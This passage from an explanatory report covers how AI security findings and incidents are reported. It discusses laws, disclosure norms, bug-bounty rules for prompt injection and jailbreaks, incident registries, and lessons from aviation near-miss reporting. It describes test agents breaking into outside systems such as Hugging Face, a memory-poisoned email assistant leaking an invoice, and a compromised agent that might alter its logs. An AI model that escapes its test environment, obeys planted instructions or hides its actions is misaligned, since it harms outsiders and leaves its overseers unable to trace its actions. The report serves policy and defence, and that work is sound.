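OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with the attorney general's office. His point about other labs has some merit, since Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems during tests. But it is a weak defense if OpenAI misled people about how safely it ran its own tests.

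A lawsuit can force a company to disclose far more than a short incident report would, but it takes longer, and officials have to know enough to bring it. California learned about the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI and Hugging Face announced it.

### Four events under each law

The table shows how each law would apply to four events if they happened now to companies the law covers. The laboratory finding is the researcher's test on her own copy of the invented email assistant. The patched flaw is EchoLeak, the failed attack is the Amazon Q case, and the evaluation that harmed outsiders is the break-in at Hugging Face. Several answers are judgments, because no court or regulator is known to have ruled on them.

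The table leaves out data-protection law, which can apply to any of these events if personal data leaks. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, the invented accountancy firm would normally have 72 hours to tell the regulator about its client's stolen invoice.

| Law | Laboratory finding | Patched product flaw | Failed attack | Evaluation that harmed outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
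| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | No | No | No | No, because the agents weren't a high-risk system |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | No | No | No, but it could appear as near-miss data in a report on a related incident | Possibly, within 5 days under the Code, if the rules cover a model still in testing |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | No | No, unless a malicious actor has exploited it | Probably, with a first warning within 24 hours | Unclear, because nobody intended an attack; any duty would fall on the maker of the exploited software |
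| California's SB 53 | No | No | No | No, according to the state, though the deception clause leaves room for argument |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | No | No | Probably the same as California, but with a 72-hour limit if it qualifies |

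## Where are findings recorded when no one has been harmed?

A finding that has harmed no one usually goes to the company that makes the product, in a private report that the public may never see. Several registries also accept such findings, but a jailbreak can easily end up in none of them. AI has no widely used equivalent of the confidential system through which American pilots report close calls.

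### How coordinated disclosure works

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher gives a company time to fix a flaw before telling everyone else. For ordinary software it goes roughly like this:

1. The researcher reports the flaw privately, with enough detail for the company to reproduce it.
2. The company triages the report, which means that its staff try to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is and decide whether their rules cover it.
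3. If they accept the report, they reserve a CVE number but don't publish it yet.
4. Engineers write, test and release a fix.
5. The company publishes an advisory and the CVE record, and the researcher publishes an account of the flaw, often on the same day.

Researchers often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, after which they will publish the flaw whether or not it has been fixed. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) uses the term "disclosure gap" for the time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the record, when the company knows about the flaw but the public doesn't. The full wait is longer because it begins when somebody finds the flaw.

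In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 96 had no public channel for reporting a flaw. About 40 percent ran bug bounty programs, which pay for valid reports. The other vendors accepted reports without paying or gave only a contact address.

### Where AI findings fit badly

Triage is harder when a flaw doesn't appear every time. Suppose the invented email assistant obeys a certain hidden instruction in 2 percent of attempts, and each attempt is independent. An engineer who tries it ten times has an 82 percent chance of seeing no failures, and would need 149 tries for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. A researcher should therefore report the text she used, how many times she tried it, and how many attempts worked.

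Piao and colleagues found that five vendors exclude AI flaws that nobody can reproduce consistently, and eight exclude flaws with no demonstrable impact. Two, including OpenAI, cite the lack of a possible patch as a reason to exclude a flaw. Only 48 of the 264 vendors mentioned AI flaws at all, and those that did often disagreed about what to accept.

| Type of finding | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
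|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up facts) | 1 | 6 |

Google gives two reasons for excluding jailbreaks from its bounty: a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible. The first reason is fair when someone gets a chatbot to swear at him, but it doesn't cover the extortionist who persuaded Claude Code to help him steal patient records, because his session harmed people who weren't using Claude. Jailbreak reports may still be read when a bounty excludes them. Google has a separate channel for reports of abuse, and at least one bounty program is specifically for universal jailbreaks.

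A weakness that many models share is also hard to report, because a private report normally goes to one company. The gibberish suffixes that Zou and colleagues developed in 2023 worked, to varying degrees, on chatbots from three companies. A researcher with such a finding has to find and persuade each company separately, and may not succeed. Piao and colleagues cite a team that reported an invisible-character attack to the makers of several commercial language systems. The team got little response, and most of the companies didn't fix the problem at the time.

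*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes that researchers describe flaws in general-purpose AI on a standard form, that companies accept a much broader range of flaws and protect good-faith testers from legal action, and that a coordinating body pass each report to everyone it might affect. Piao and colleagues found some form of legal protection in only 67 percent of the policies that mention AI and 18 percent of the others. Passing reports on would help most with weaknesses that several systems share, but it would also give more people working attacks before anyone had a fix.

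### Four places to record a finding

| Channel | What it covers | What happens to a report | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | A flaw in a particular product | The flaw gets a number that everyone can use to track it | Anyone |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Weaknesses in AI systems, including bias and poor performance | Editors give it a number, a short description and risk labels | Anyone |
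| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Events in AI systems that are in real use | MITRE removes identifying details and shares the rest | Approved members |
| Agent Incident Registry | Publicly disclosed failures of AI agents, attacks on them and demonstrations | Curators check the source and record whether anyone was harmed | Anyone |

AVID has the broadest scope of the four. One entry describes a biased model that rates the mood of sentences. Its rating of the neutral phrase "This film was filmed in [country]" changes with the country. No security team would treat that as a vulnerability, but it could matter to a business that uses the model to sort customer reviews. Few people contribute to AVID, however. Krawczyk and colleagues found only 40 vulnerabilities, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten reports, two from 2025.

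MITRE, the American nonprofit that also runs the CVE list, opened its AI incident-sharing scheme in 2024. Anyone can submit an incident, and MITRE then considers the submitter's organization for joining the group that receives the anonymized data. According to MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024), useful details include the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the attack was detected. IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024) reports that MITRE required few fields to encourage submissions. The drawback is that outsiders can't check what the members learn.

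The Agent Incident Registry, proposed in September 2026, collects public disclosures rather than private reports. Kumar and colleagues gathered 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source, including 115 duplicates. Each record needs a working link and a supporting quotation. EchoLeak is recorded only as a demonstrated capability. A criminal campaign that later exploits a recorded flaw gets its own record if it has a separate source and raises a separate question about harm. A demonstration can also count as realized harm, as when a researcher's test ran code on the machines of 16 people who hadn't consented.

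The registry's curators work for a company that sells security products for agents, which gives them an interest in agents appearing dangerous. They disclose this conflict and plan a correction process independent of their employer, but that process wasn't running when they completed the September data.

Suppose a researcher finds that a common role-play prompt gets a chatbot to write scam emails. Many bounty programs would reject the report, and the finding probably wouldn't get a CVE number. MITRE's scheme covers events in real use, and Kumar and colleagues exclude text-only jailbreaks unless there is a concrete security or safety failure. AVID might accept the finding, but few people seem to be adding to AVID. The finding's best chance of a lasting public record may be a news story that an editor at the AI Incident Database files as an issue.

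### What a report on a compromised agent should contain

For *Beyond Predictable Paths*, two lead authors drew on 23 experts from universities and industry to work out what investigators need to know after someone attacks an agent. Suppose the invented email assistant saves a hidden instruction to its memory on Monday and leaks an invoice on Friday. By the list that Pustozerova and colleagues drew up, the record should include:

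- the assistant's messages with its user and the reasoning it produced at each step;
- everything it read, with the source and version, and everything it wrote to memory;
- the tools it could have used, the ones it did use, and exactly what it sent and received;
- how much it could do without approval, and whether a person approved the forwarding;
- whose identity and permissions it was using, and who or what gave it the task;
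- any other agents involved and the messages between them.

Friday's conversation alone would make the leak look like a spontaneous error. The memory record would lead the investigator back to Monday's email.

Much of this evidence disappears unless the system saves it at the time. An agent chooses tools, data and helper agents as it works, so the combination that led to the leak may never have existed during testing. By the time anyone investigates, the attacker may have changed the web page the agent read, and the injected text may no longer be in the agent's context. Each component may also have worked as designed, and the failure may have come only from how they interacted. So an investigator who repeats the user's request could see nothing unusual.

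Even complete logs can be hard to interpret. A record that an agent clicked a certain spot on a web page is of little use unless the investigator knows the spot was the "approve" button. Pustozerova and colleagues also want the logs to be tamper-resistant, since a compromised agent might alter them to hide what it did.

Keeping all this takes storage and creates privacy problems, and a public report couldn't include most of it. Ezell and colleagues sensibly make separate recommendations for what a report should contain and for what companies should keep and show to investigators on request. A short report could then alert others to a danger without exposing the user's inbox.

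### What aviation learned from near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and just missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

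The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 to fill that gap. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others send in reports voluntarily, and an analyst removes anything that could identify the reporter. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for the system but has NASA run it so that reporters stay anonymous and more of them come forward. The FAA also offers reporters some protection from fines and from action against their licenses, according to NASA.

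NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports through the system and issued over 8,150 safety alerts. The reports contributed to a 1981 rule that limits what crews may do and discuss during critical parts of a flight, and to the development of collision-avoidance equipment. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The system's record is therefore strong evidence that people will report close calls and that regulators can learn from them, but weaker evidence about how many lives it has saved.

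Near misses are also far more common than disasters, which gives investigators more to study. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. Nobody knows whether AI has a similar ratio.

OpenAI's tests roughly parallel the Dulles case, since a team there noticed the agents' message board about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A warning then would have given other companies a reason to check their own test environments. But events can't be reported until someone notices them, and Anthropic didn't discover the January break-in until August. Automated monitors won't catch everything. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

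### Should near-miss reports be mandatory?

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes combining mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports and reports from the public. Dixon and Frase argue that voluntary reporting isn't enough because in healthcare it missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare. Their follow-up, which CSET published in January 2025, sets out what a mandatory report should contain and recommends that an independent agency investigate incidents. It counts near misses as incidents, and Sidhu and colleagues cite it as an argument for making companies report every incident and near miss, however minor.

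Aviation's example only partly supports that proposal, since the American system for reporting close calls is voluntary. But voluntary systems can fail. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the aviation model, again with NASA in charge, and Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined. They think AI companies may also be reluctant to join such a system, because these companies compete fiercely and already resist sharing technical details. Unions helped run some of the FAA's other reporting programs, but the AI industry has almost none.

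An obvious objection to a mandate is the number of reports it would produce. NASA received 8,846 reports in February 2026 and issued 36 alerts, which shows that a specialist staff can handle a large volume. But an AI company could block more injected prompts in a day than NASA receives reports in a year. A mandate would therefore need a threshold. The AI Incident Database's rule is a reasonable starting point because it usually excludes attempts that the system's own filter stopped.

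The threshold also has to be hard to evade. Wei and Heim describe American states that excused companies from reporting stolen data if it was encrypted. Companies then stayed silent even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent.

The burden of near-miss reporting is harder to assess, because AI has no widely adopted system for it. Sidhu and colleagues warn that it could burden both companies and authorities, especially if people have to read every report. A short first report, with more detail only when an investigator asks for it, would limit that burden. Requiring everything on Pustozerova and colleagues' list for every close call would probably overwhelm everyone involved.

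Companies also have good reason to fear the legal consequences of reporting a near miss. California's complaint against OpenAI cites the company's own admissions to the attorney general, and a lawyer who has read it might well advise against voluntarily reporting one. Wei and Heim suggest separating reporting systems meant for learning from those meant to hold companies responsible, because the threat of fines discourages candor. The law can still require reports while protecting the people who make them. Pustozerova and colleagues point to an EU aviation regulation that combines mandatory and voluntary reporting with the removal of identifying details and non-punitive treatment.

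Anonymity will be harder to achieve in AI than in aviation because the United States has many pilots but only a few companies that train the most advanced models. Readers could narrow a report of a thousand agents escaping from a hacking test to perhaps half a dozen companies, even with every name removed. Protection from penalties would therefore matter more than anonymity, but that protection shouldn't cover harm that has already happened.

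Reports can also reveal confidential information. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attacker who deliberately causes a reportable event so that the victim has to disclose it. Someone could file invented reports and compare them with published totals to work out what a competitor had reported. Publishing broad categories instead of narratives reduces these risks but makes reports less useful to engineers, who need to know what went wrong. MITRE's approach of sharing more with approved members is a workable compromise, as long as the members keep the information confidential.

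### Should researchers publish the details?

Publishing a working attack helps security teams test their defenses but also gives criminals something to copy. In the Cline case, an attacker very probably reused a payload from a researcher's public test. But keeping a flaw secret leaves users exposed to anyone else who finds it and removes much of the pressure on the company to fix it. Cline dealt with Khan's finding only after he published it.

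How much to publish should depend partly on who can act on the details. Publication is safest when a company has already fixed a hosted product, as Microsoft had with EchoLeak. The details may still help attackers target similar products, but they also help the makers of those products. When customers have to install the fix themselves, publication of the exact attack text can usually wait until they have had time to install it.

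If no fix exists, a researcher can still tell people how to protect themselves. People who used Claude for Chrome in "Act without asking" mode could have switched that mode off after reading Manifold's warning, without needing the code that forged a click. Adversa AI described the Grok leak but withheld the working text. Withholding the text stops people who can only copy and paste, but a skilled attacker may be able to reconstruct it from the description.

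Jailbreaks are the hardest case because there may never be a complete fix to wait for. Publishing a prompt that gets a chatbot to swear does little damage. If a prompt gets useful help with a biological weapon, the researcher should share it privately with the developers of the affected models and publish only which models failed, how often, and whether the developers responded.
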